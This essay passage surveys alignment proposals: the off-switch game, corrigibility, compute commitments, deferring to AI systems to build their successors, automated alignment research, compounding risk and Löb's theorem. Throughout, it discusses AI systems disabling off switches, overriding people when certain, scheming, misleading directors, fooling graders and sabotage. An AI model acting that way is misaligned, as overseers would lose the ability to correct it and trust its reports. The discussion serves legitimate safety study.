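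Designers can also make the agent itself less dangerous. Bengio and colleagues mention restricting its knowledge to one field, limiting what it can do and making it plan only a short way ahead. Such limits give up some benefits, but Marklund and colleagues proved that, in their model, a weaker system can do better than a stronger one when its objective is flawed. An agent limited to protein chemistry and one laboratory's machines might still find a good drug, though it would be a poor choice for ending a famine.

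### Systems that are unsure what people want

Russell would still build an agent, but one that is uncertain of its goal. He and his colleagues model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both do well when the person gets what she wants, and the machine has to learn her wants from what she says and does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a small version of this idea to study when a machine would let someone switch it off. Russell is one of the paper's four authors. Suppose an AI system has a plan for treating cancer. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the hospital and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because it overlooks something that patients care about. The system has three options:

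- It can go ahead without asking, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the hospital's director about the plan and let her decide. If she approves the plan when it is good and switches the system off when it is bad, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking the director scores 6 points higher than the next best option. The system has no reason to disable its off switch, because the director would press it only if the plan was bad, and the system doesn't want to carry out a bad plan. This reasoning doesn't apply to a shutdown caused by lightning, which is no more likely to strike when the plan is bad.

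In this example, if the plan has a probability *p* of being good, asking beats the next best option by

min(10*p*, 20(1 − *p*))

The first amount is what the hospital would miss if the system simply switched itself off. The second is the expected harm of going ahead without asking. At 60%, these are 6 and 8, so the gain is 6. As the system becomes surer that the plan is good, the second amount shrinks towards zero:

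| Chance that the plan is good | Go ahead without asking | Ask a director who never errs | Ask a director who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.00 | 6.00 | 5.30 |
| 90% | 7.00 | 9.00 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 9.40 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.50 |

This is a partial answer to the complaint that supervision wastes time. If asking a director who never errs takes half a point off the score, the system should still ask when it is 60% or 90% sure, but not when it is 99% sure. A cancer research system could then choose its own experiments on cells and ask only about matters such as risks to volunteers, where it is less sure what people would accept.

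But by the same logic, a system that is already certain has no reason to ask. It can't learn anything from the director's answer, even if she never makes a mistake, and if she sometimes does, asking makes things worse. If she errs 5% of the time, the system does better to act without asking once it is more than about 97.4% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system that is certain what a person wants will wait for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. They also study a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and find the same tension between the system's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their analysis to any kind of belief and any pattern of human error.

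An AI can sometimes be right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. No sensible person would give the toddler an off switch. The worry is that a superintelligence might see every adult in much the same way. A system that is 99% sure of its judgment will go ahead just as readily when that judgment is wrong.

### Why doubt is hard to preserve

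A superintelligence would probably not stay unsure about what people want for long, since it could learn from billions of conversations, books and medical records. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the system's only source of this information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if there are other sources, the system might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know from them and then decide for itself.

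Designers could make the system doubt itself more than the evidence warrants. It would then keep asking, but it would be less useful because it could no longer tell which of its plans were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the system can choose from. This is a problem for open-ended goals, which leave the system an enormous number of possible actions.

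The simple game also assumes that the director understands the situation at least as well as the system does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds new reasons for a system to disable its off switch. Suppose laboratory results make the system 90% sure that its plan is good, but the director hasn't seen them and would refuse. Asking her is worth 0, while going ahead is worth 7. Showing her the results works well if they are short, but a superintelligence might have evidence that would take her years to understand.

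A supporter of Russell's approach can reply that uncertainty is still much better than the fixed goals in the classic case. A system that assigns even a 10% chance to having misunderstood the hospital would ask before giving anyone a tumour. This would probably prevent many ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that people can still stop the system once it becomes certain.

### Systems that accept correction

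A corrigible system would let people stop it even when it was sure they were wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the problem as designing a system that people can switch off safely, that neither prevents nor causes a shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well.

These requirements are hard to meet together. In 2015 Soares and three colleagues studied how to adjust a system's goal so that it would have no reason to resist being switched off. For example, the system in the classic case would gain 60 percentage points by avoiding shutdown. Designers could remove that incentive by crediting it with those points whenever they switch it off.

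According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach can at best make a system indifferent to being switched off. Such a system has no reason to break its off switch, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one or tell anyone about it. The credit must also be exactly right. If designers set it at 65 points, the system would prefer to be off, and it might frighten its operators into pressing the switch.

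Designers could instead train the system to dislike defying people. That dislike would have to stay strong enough as the system took on bigger jobs, and it would have to cover quiet forms of defiance, such as giving the director a misleading summary.

### Who does the correcting

Even a perfectly corrigible system would be only as good as the people who correct it. In the off-switch example, if the director makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, asking her is worth 6 − 14*e* points. At 5%, this gives the 5.3 points in the table. At about 43%, it falls to zero, and beyond that the hospital would do better to leave the system off. A board whose members have forgotten how to run a hospital could easily be that unreliable. They might cancel a good treatment because its name sounds alarming, or approve a bad one because it is presented well.

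Better explanations and a second opinion would help people who mean well, but not when the person in charge wants the wrong thing. Suppose a government tells a corrigible superintelligence to reduce crime and later tells it to count peaceful protest as a crime. The system would accept this correction as readily as an order to stop spying on people. A system with firm principles of its own might refuse to arrest the protesters, but it could also refuse to switch off when its principles turn out to be mistaken.

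Splitting the authority could reduce this problem. For instance, any one of five officials might be able to stop the system, while all five would have to agree before it gained new powers. A tyrant would then have to control all five to expand the system's powers, and a single honest official could halt it. However, a single foolish or corrupt official could halt a cancer cure. The arrangement also leaves open who chooses the officials, and the people affected by the system might live in countries that have no say in it. Finally, a corrigible system might not build corrigible successors.

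### More computing power for patients

Several proposals made in 2026 would limit what companies do with their computers rather than what a particular AI system may do. In an essay published that August, *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that superintelligence should be a tool of invention that everyone can direct. One of his examples is someone who uses it to discover a drug for a relative's disease.

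In September, Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. He wanted companies to commit "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same in turn (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown*, 2026). Meta says it has already made this commitment (Thomas, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Zuckerberg thinks that competition and the threat of lawsuits give every company enough reason to be careful.

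Thayer, who wants AI companies to concentrate on disease, proposes in Townhall that each leading developer commit at least 75% of its computing power to businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. The outside evaluators whom companies agreed to admit under September's White House accord could check compliance. He also wants President Trump to direct the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses AI for scientific research, towards curing cancer. Several developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the programme.

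These ideas have some appeal because patients could benefit sooner and less computing power would go to building systems that people may not be able to control. A share of computing power is also easier to check than a company's good intentions.

However, limiting the share of computing power that goes towards self-improvement doesn't limit the total amount. Thayer cites an unsourced estimate that developers spend less than 40% of their computing power on using their systems, and he says the rest goes towards self-improvement. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and spends 60 on self-improvement. The 75% rule would cut that to 25. But if the company's total later grew to 240 units, it could spend 60 on self-improvement again, so the rule would have reduced the work only temporarily. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but it would be much closer to the slowdown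 that Zuckerberg rejects.

Companies would also have to agree on what counts as serving people. The share of computing power spent on users is a proxy objective, and a company could raise it without doing people any good. If a customer uses a coding agent to design a better AI system, the computing power both serves a customer and helps build a successor. A social media company could meet the target with chatbots that keep teenagers online all night. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) accuses Zuckerberg of addicting teenagers to his platforms throughout the 2010s with little apparent thought for the consequences. Thomas notes that Meta recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, although it admitted no wrongdoing.

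Zuckerberg's hope that everyone will direct their own superintelligence also depends on who owns the computers. Goodman (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that a few companies reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. A person who rents a superintelligence from one of them can direct it only as long as the company allows.

Thayer suggests that a lack of computing power may now hold medicine back more than a lack of ideas. McCarty would add a lack of laboratory measurements, which a computer can't supply on its own. But even if Thayer is right, devoting more computing power to patients doesn't settle how much a system may do without asking them. A company could let a customer tell a superintelligence to cure cancer by any means it chose, and every hour of the work would count towards the 75%.

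## The case for letting an aligned system build its successor

People may be unable to build an AI system that could cure cancer. A hospital might have a research system that reports its mistakes and lets the director switch it off, but isn't clever enough to find the cure. That system might be able to design one that could. If the director trusts it, she has some reason to let it try, since it would probably understand the new system better than anyone on her staff.

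Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and eventually take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one. He thought the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings".

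Good (1965) published his best-known version of the argument six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good favoured building one, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

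Good also expected that designers would first have to learn more about the human brain or human thought. Companies have since trained very capable systems without learning much about either, and without understanding in detail how those systems reach their answers. People can therefore build systems they can't fully check, and a successor designed by an AI system would be even harder to check.

### Why people might need the help

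Good's argument is about what machines could do. The modern case adds that people may be unable to make a superintelligence safe without help from AI. Carlsmith points out that people are slow and scarce compared with AI systems. If AI speeds up the work of making systems more capable but aligning them still depends on people, alignment will fall behind.

Suppose a company has one team researching AI abilities and another researching alignment, working at the same time, and each needs a year per generation of AI. If AI makes only the abilities team ten times as fast, the company could have ten new generations after a year but enough alignment research for one. It could avoid this by slowing the abilities team, and Carlsmith wants companies to be ready to do so, but he doubts that they or their governments will manage it for long.

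Carlsmith suggests aiming first for a system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He argues that if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align this weaker system, so they lose nothing by trying it first. If they couldn't, they might still be able to align the weaker system, which could then help them align a superintelligence.

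The argument is sound, but it only compares two ways of building superintelligence. Someone who thinks people should never build it, or should wait for decades, can accept every step and still oppose building it now. Carlsmith also considers enhancing human researchers, for example by copying a person's brain in software, since an enhanced human might have human values from the start. He worries that this would take more time than anyone is likely to allow.

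### Many small steps

The hope that AI can align its successors rests largely on the idea that the move to far more capable systems can be made in smaller steps. Joshua Clymer's *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) uses this idea to answer a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Clymer thinks an AI takeover is plausible but that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too sure of it. As he reads them, they argue that developers can train a system only on tasks they can grade, in situations where it can't do much harm, so nobody can predict what it will do once it becomes far more capable and gains options that never came up in training.

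Clymer replies that developers could spread this change over many generations:

1. They train agents on research tasks that would take human experts about 12 months, and check that the agents follow instructions.
2. They ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks.
3. They ask the new system to build one that also follows instructions in other fields, such as leadership and diplomacy, and so on.

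If each system can do tasks twice as long as its predecessor could, ten doublings lead from one year of work to more than a thousand. No system has to align one vastly more capable than itself. Clymer acknowledges that this works only if building a trustworthy 24-month agent is a job that a 12-month agent can do.

He proposes two ways for a weaker system to check a stronger one. Many 12-month agents could work together to grade a single 24-month agent. They could also test it on questions whose answers they already have, such as forecasting historical events that they have kept out of its training. Having the answers would let them grade work they could not do themselves. This works well for forecasting, but they would have no answer key for whether the new agent would behave well with more power than it has ever had.

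The first agents only need to follow instructions on research tasks much like the ones they trained on. Nobody would be giving them unlimited power, so they don't need to pass what Clymer calls the "god emperor test", which a system passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even when it could have unlimited power. Clymer doubts that most people would pass. A seemingly kind friend at college told Clymer that, with such power, he would kill everyone alive and replace them with matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible.

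Even that may be difficult. Clymer notes that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also learn to follow them in other languages and in programming. That is encouraging, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 understood their instructions and broke them anyway. One critic in the discussion of Clymer's essay recalls an experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because human graders couldn't see the difference and rewarded it. The critic expects agents to learn to fool graders in the same way with arguments about whether an alignment plan will work.

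### What the first systems would have to be good at

The most detailed account of handing this work over is Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt published in February 2026. He uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. He focuses mainly on a developer that has to hurry because less careful rivals are close behind. He says deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that he would much prefer more time.

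A brilliant programmer with poor judgement would be a bad choice for this job. Greenblatt wants the first systems to match top human experts at several kinds of work that are hard to check:

- They need to do alignment research, including the parts that resemble philosophy more than engineering.
- They must foresee safety problems before these appear.
- They must make good strategic decisions when they get little feedback, such as when to build a more capable system and when to wait.
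- They need the wisdom to notice when their own reasoning has gone wrong.

They would also have to keep this up for a long time. Greenblatt imagines thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies working together for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, which would give each copy a decade or two of experience. The copies could talk each other into strange beliefs, as an isolated group of people might. Companies have a strong commercial reason to build systems that write good code, but a weaker one to build systems that stay sensible after 20 years of talking to each other.

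Greenblatt thinks that matching human experts would probably be enough, although this isn't obvious, because the experts disagree about nearly everything important in the field. He names four well-known people with very different views and guesses that systems with the judgement of any one of them would be good enough, although poor judgement might make the work several times slower. The systems could also combine several ways of reasoning. A commenter on *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* objects that human experts each act on their own view instead, and that systems that learned from them might do the same. Greenblatt replies that he had already allowed for such biases, but he thinks it is a fair point that AI companies may prefer to rely on their own way of thinking.

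### Why to stop just above the minimum

Greenblatt recommends deferring to systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. He would not wait for the most capable system available, even if it would be better at research.

His main reason is scheming, where a system pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. He expects more capable systems to be more likely to scheme. People can also check a weaker system's work more easily, and are slightly more likely to recover if they trust the wrong one. Thieves or a would-be dictator could also do less with a weaker system.

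A weaker system works more slowly, but Greenblatt thinks this matters little because people will be slower still. Suppose they need three months to prepare for the handover, and the first job afterwards would take human researchers a year. A system 20 times as fast as people would finish that job in 18 days, and one 500 times as fast would finish it in less than a day. Including preparation, the totals are about 108 and 91 days, and saving 17 days would rarely justify a much higher risk of scheming.

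This advice only works if there is a safe level of ability to stop at. Greenblatt worries that the job might require systems to learn from as few examples as the best human experts do. A system that learned that efficiently and also trained on far more material than anyone can read in a lifetime might soon become superhuman at nearly everything. He guesses that such efficient learning isn't necessary, but he isn't confident. If he is wrong, the weakest system that can do the job may already be very dangerous.

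### The basin of good deference

The first systems would not have to be perfectly aligned if they worked to improve the alignment of later ones. Greenblatt calls the starting points from which this works the "basin of good deference", by analogy with a bowl. A marble that starts anywhere inside the bowl rolls towards the bottom, but one that starts just outside rolls away.

On this view, a system that is only just aligned enough might be slightly too eager to please, but honest enough to tell people so and to build a successor that is less so. The successor would be better at finding faults and would remove more of them. If the systems were also corrigible, people could correct any faults they missed. But Greenblatt thinks a system also has to be wise. An obedient system with poor judgement might honestly recommend a successor that turned out to be a disaster.

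He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but doesn't know how hard it is to get into. However, "make sure your successors are aligned" is itself an open-ended goal, and Greenblatt admits that people can't check the results effectively. Supporters of this approach are therefore choosing to take the risk with one open-ended goal because success there would make the others safer.

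An invented example shows how much depends on whether each generation improves the next. Suppose the first system has an alignment error of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (perfect alignment) to 1 (complete misalignment). Each generation multiplies the error by 0.8 in one case and by 1.1 in the other.

| Generations after the first system | Error if multiplied by 0.8 each time | Error if multiplied by 1.1 each time |
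|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.67 |

The dispute is over whether errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next. Greenblatt and Clymer hope that a good start leads to shrinking errors. People who expect growing errors often say that a successor's capability is easier to judge than its alignment, so each generation will improve ability faster than alignment. Nobody has measured the multiplier for real systems, and measuring it early would be difficult because the differences are small at first. After one generation, the errors in the example are 0.08 and 0.11, which a test could easily fail to tell apart.

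If errors grow, a smaller initial error only delays large ones. When the second chain starts with an error of 0.01 instead of 0.10, it still reaches 0.67, but about 24 generations later. That delay lasts decades if each system takes years to build its successor, but less than six months if each takes a week. On Greenblatt's account, the initial error also matters because it helps determine whether errors shrink or grow.

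Even if each generation reduces the errors it inherits, some error might remain. For example, if each generation multiplies the old error by 0.8 but adds 0.01 of its own, the total settles at 0.05. Whether that is acceptable would depend on the kind of error. A slight preference for long reports would be harmless, but even a little willingness to mislead the director would become more serious as the systems gained power.

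The example also leaves out scheming, which doesn't grow gradually in the same way. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of secretly working against its makers, and no later generation would undo the damage. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one such failure is about 33%. The first systems would therefore need to be good at catching schemers as well as reducing ordinary faults.

### The price of keeping successors aligned

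Each generation has to put some effort into keeping the next one aligned and wise. Greenblatt measures that effort as a proportion of the effort that goes into making systems more capable, and compares it to a tax. He thinks it could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as systems improve, or ten times the effort that goes into capability.

The alignment tax, the extra work needed to align each generation, matters most when there are rivals. Suppose two companies are each 12 generations away from a system capable of preventing most disasters, and each generation takes a week of capability work. A reckless company that does no alignment work gets there in 12 weeks. If alignment adds 50% to the work, a careful company takes 18 weeks, so it needs a head start of at least six weeks to avoid finishing second. If alignment takes ten times as much work as capability, the careful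 company takes 132 weeks and needs a head start of more than two years.

Greenblatt expects the tax to fall eventually, partly because he thinks alignment research benefits more from an abundance of thinking than capability research does. The AI systems could also gain time by persuading governments to slow everyone down or by giving rivals better alignment methods. He also mentions sabotaging foreign adversaries. A company that told its system to keep later generations safe might not realise it had also given the system a motive to attack another country's computers.

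Greenblatt puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks successfully at "pretty high (>90%?)", provided the handover starts well and the systems have a small or moderate lead, such as a month. For most of the essay, he also assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately and that their tests of the systems' behaviour are not badly misleading. He thinks scheming systems probably account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare.

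The 90% is therefore the chance of success after the good start Greenblatt describes, not the chance that the whole plan works. If developers had a 60% chance of achieving that start, for example, and were certain to fail without it, their overall chance would be 54%. The 90% is Greenblatt's considered guess after years of thinking about the problem, and he doesn't derive it from data or a model. It deserves some weight, but it isn't a good reason for a government to stop worrying.

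People could also spoil a handover that was going well. If the system advised the company to slow down, the company might tell it to carry on as fast as possible. An honest system with good judgement might say that the company had been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train it to be less frank. Greenblatt points out that such training would damage the qualities that make a system worth deferring to.

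### How automated alignment research could fail

All these plans require AI to do good alignment research, and Carlsmith examines how that could go wrong even before anyone hands over control. A scheming system might deliberately do the research badly. Developers might have too few examples of good alignment research to train the system on, since the field is young and has few experts. They might neglect the tedious work of giving the system suitable tools. Or they might build an excellent automated researcher but give it too little computing power or time to finish.

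Carlsmith pays most attention to a different problem, that people may be unable to tell good research from bad. This can happen even when the system isn't scheming. If developers reward a system for papers that look convincing, it may learn to write such papers whether or not their methods work. A human researcher can fool her colleagues too, but they usually have good reason to believe she is trying to find the truth. They may have much less evidence about an AI system's aims.

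Some kinds of alignment research are easier to judge than others. Some of it looks like ordinary science. A researcher trains one model with a new method and another without it, then counts how often each lies. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this work, because people have a good record of judging experiments. Conceptual research is harder to judge. Someone might argue, for example, that a training method will stop working once a system understands the method's purpose. People mostly assess such arguments by thinking about them, and experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

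Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, automated researchers could plant errors in a thousand arguments and measure how many each checking method finds. This order is sensible, and the work would be useful even if it never led to superintelligence. But a method that catches planted errors may miss errors nobody has thought of. Carlsmith thinks that safely automating alignment research has a real chance of success, but that failure is also plausible.

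### What automated researchers have managed

The best recent experimental evidence comes from a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI systems to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The systems proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once while keeping most of its general ability.

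The strongest methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the automated researchers had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one those researchers had worked with. Giving the automated researchers ideas from experienced human researchers to start from did not improve the results.

The success with larger models is some reason to hope that alignment methods will carry over to a successor, but a model 4.7 times as large isn't necessarily much more capable. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that public tests can already measure, so the automated researchers could see whether they were making progress. Carlsmith expects automation to go well in that situation. The automated researchers did not have to discover a new kind of fault or decide whether a test measured the right thing.

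A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), gave agents much less guidance and got worse results. It used two good papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. Agents received each paper's main research question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress towards answering either question.

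Two papers are a small sample, authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own, and stronger models have appeared since July. Still, the contrast with the work of Chen and colleagues is roughly what Carlsmith would predict. Deciding which research questions matter is also one of the abilities Greenblatt wants before anyone defers to an AI. An agent could be an excellent engineer and still judge poorly whether its successor is safe.

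### How much AI research AI already does

Companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In June the company said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software in May. That figure doesn't measure how often Claude decided what a program should do, since an engineer may have told it exactly what to write.

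OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The company relied on its own measurements, and its agents still complete only a minority of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

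An account from outside these two companies is similar. *Atria Dawn* (2026), by a team with members at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how people and agents built an AI model together. The team analysed 769 task records from 56 participants, who judged that about a third of the tasks they had completed with AI would have been infeasible without it. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, but people made most of the final decisions. These figures are also self-reported, and people may misjudge what they could have done without help.

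The Fudan team points out that a model can get better at the tasks it trains on without getting better at developing the next model, so progress in one generation doesn't guarantee faster progress in the next. The team also notes that agents with the same assumptions may share blind spots. If they do, having a thousand copies check a successor could be much less reassuring than having a thousand independent researchers check it.

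None of this has yet produced the runaway progress that Good predicted. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and its 26% figure doesn't imply one. If Claude took over 26% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and finished its part instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over at least half of the work, including some of the decisions that people still make.

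## The case against letting it build its successor

Critics of this plan can accept that AI systems will soon do most AI research, but they doubt that anybody would notice in time if the research went wrong. A hospital finds out that a cancer drug is useless when its patients fail to recover, but a company might not find out that its alignment method is useless until the system it trained is too capable to stop.

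### Work that only looks right

Some critics use the word "slop" for work that passes a quick review but is wrong. Slop could do a lot of damage even if reviewers were quite good. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which 100 work. Reviewers approve 95 of those 100, but they also approve a fifth of the other 900. Only about 35% of the 275 approved methods work. If the systems learn to write more persuasive proposals and reviewers approve 60% of the bad ones, the share of approved methods that work falls to about 15%.

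A second review would help if the new reviewers made different mistakes. In the original case, it would leave about 90 good methods and 36 bad ones, so about 71% of those left would work.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people can rely on the systems to correct such mistakes later. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that an AI able to rewrite itself will fix whatever it regards as a flaw. They compare it to a serial killer, who would become more dangerous, not kinder, if he grew more intelligent and disciplined. Even a system given some humane goals might reflect on them, decide it preferred others and undo its developers' progress in an afternoon.

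They also think people probably can't get AI to do their "alignment homework" for them. They argue that a safe handover requires people to recognise slop and to align the first system so well that its far more capable descendants stay aligned. Anyone who could do both would already have solved the hardest parts of aligning a superintelligence, so the handover would save little work.

Greenblatt and Clymer could reply that the first system has to align only the next one, which is slightly more capable. People also hand important work to others without a complete theory of human motives, as when a hospital board appoints a director. That is a good answer to the claim that a handover requires a complete solution, but boards have long experience of human directors, who can't rewrite their own minds.

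The comparison with the serial killer also works in the other direction. A system that wanted people to correct it would see any reluctance to accept correction as a flaw and try to remove it, which is what supporters expect to happen in the basin of good deference. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a strong case against starting with a badly misaligned system and hoping it improves, but a weaker one against starting with a nearly aligned system, if anybody can build it.

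### How small risks add up

Even a good alignment method might fail occasionally, and this risk, like the risk of scheming, builds up over a long chain of successors. If each generation has a 1% chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance that 20 in a row go well is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 5% per generation, it falls to about 36%.

| Chance of failure in each generation | Chance that 10 generations all go well | Chance that 20 all go well | Chance that 50 all go well |
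|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

A developer would need to keep the risk of failure in each generation to about 0.5% to have a 90% chance of getting through 20 generations. Nobody knows what the real risk would be or how to measure it.

The table may overstate the risk because it treats failures as independent, like separate rolls of a die. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a method is unsound and fails every time, and a 95% chance that it never fails. Each generation still has a 5% risk of failure, but the chance that all 20 succeed is 95% instead of 36%. Systems may also get better at aligning their successors. If the first handover has a 5% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the chance that they all succeed is about 90%, however many there are.

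But the assumption could also be too optimistic, because more capable systems may be harder to check. If the risk starts at 1% and doubles after every five generations, the chance of getting through 20 generations without a failure is 46%, compared with 82% if the risk stays at 1%. Developers might also miss a failure. A successor that hid its aims would help to design and test the next system, so developers might count several more generations as safe before they discovered the problem. A long run of apparent successes would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

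### Why a system can't prove its successor safe

Testing is even less adequate if a system makes many small changes to itself. Keeping the total risk below 10% over a billion changes would require the risk of each to be no more than about one in ten billion, and no ordinary test could establish that. Some researchers therefore hoped to build a system that would change itself only after proving mathematically that the change was safe. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a serious obstacle to this approach.

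They called it the problem of "tiling agents", because each agent should be able to approve another of the same kind, as one tile follows another across a floor. Abram Demski, who still works on the problem, describes it in *Seeking Collaborators* as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. The obstacle arises as follows:

1. A system acts only when it can prove, using a fixed set of logical rules, that the action is safe. We can call the rules T.
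2. It considers building a more capable successor that also acts only on proofs in T.
3. It can't work out everything the successor will do. If it could, it would hardly need the successor.
4. It therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds. Whatever the successor does, it will first have proved in T that the action is safe, so the action will be safe.
5. This reasoning assumes that whatever T proves is true. Since the system acts only on proofs in T, it has to prove that assumption in T as well.

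Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, blocks the last step. If □S means "T can prove S", the theorem states:

If T proves (□S → S), then T proves S.

If a formal system T can prove that a statement would be true if T proved it, then T can prove the statement. If T could prove this about every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones, so its proofs would be worthless.

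For example, suppose the formal system T can prove that if "this poison is safe" is provable in T, then the poison is safe. Logicians have a standard way to construct a self-referential sentence, L: "If T can prove L, this poison is safe."

1. Suppose T can prove L. T can then also prove that it can prove L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with L itself, T can prove that the poison is safe.
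2. We assumed that if T can prove the poison is safe, it is safe. So if T can prove L, the poison is safe.
3. But that is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
4. T can therefore prove that the poison is safe.

The argument does not depend on what is in the bottle, so a system that trusted its own proofs about poisons in this way could prove that any poison was safe.

The obstacle applies no matter how clever the successor is. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a change to its code can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. The obstacle also affects systems that don't prove theorems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves. Most models of agents in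 game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics.

### Ways round the obstacle

One repair gives the first system stronger rules of proof than its successor. If the first system uses T plus the assumption that T is reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor needs still weaker rules for the system it builds, and the rules keep weakening with each generation. A developer who wanted 20 successors would have to start the first system 20 levels above the last.

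*Paradoxes of rational agency* instead replaces truth with a weaker notion, roughly what an agent has good grounds to assert. It also suggests letting the successor think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The original system would then judge one conclusion at a time, which is much easier than vouching for every conclusion the successor will reach. A hospital could have its old research system check each proposal from a new one, but the checks would limit how fast the new system could work.

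*Löb-Safe Logics* proposes two new logics that avoid the contradiction while keeping something close to human knowledge and belief. Other researchers give up certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It concludes that the mathematical limits constrain self-improvement but don't rule it out.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport published a tiling theorem in 2025 that assumes an agent makes no mistakes about what its future self will judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if it does make mistakes. It argues that the errors don't grow, so an agent that misjudges its future choices by one point can overrate a change to itself by at most one point. Unless the error shrinks as the agent learns, however, it will be a permanent obstacle.

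A company can still train a successor, because neither a neural network nor its developers need a proof of safety before they act. Löb's theorem shows only that a certain kind of reasoner can't establish the successor's safety in a certain way, not that the successor would be dangerous. People trust their colleagues and their own future selves without a proof, and they are often right to.

The missing proof matters more when more changes go unchecked. Good evidence might be enough for 20 generations with months of testing between them, but not for a billion changes in a week, which is when people would most want a proof. Demski's work has moved closer to the situation in real companies. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile on a research training programme's website, he now models human scientific and philosophical progress as one learner and AI progress as another. Both learners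 assign probabilities instead of demanding proofs, and he asks when one should trust the other.

### Proving the wrong thing

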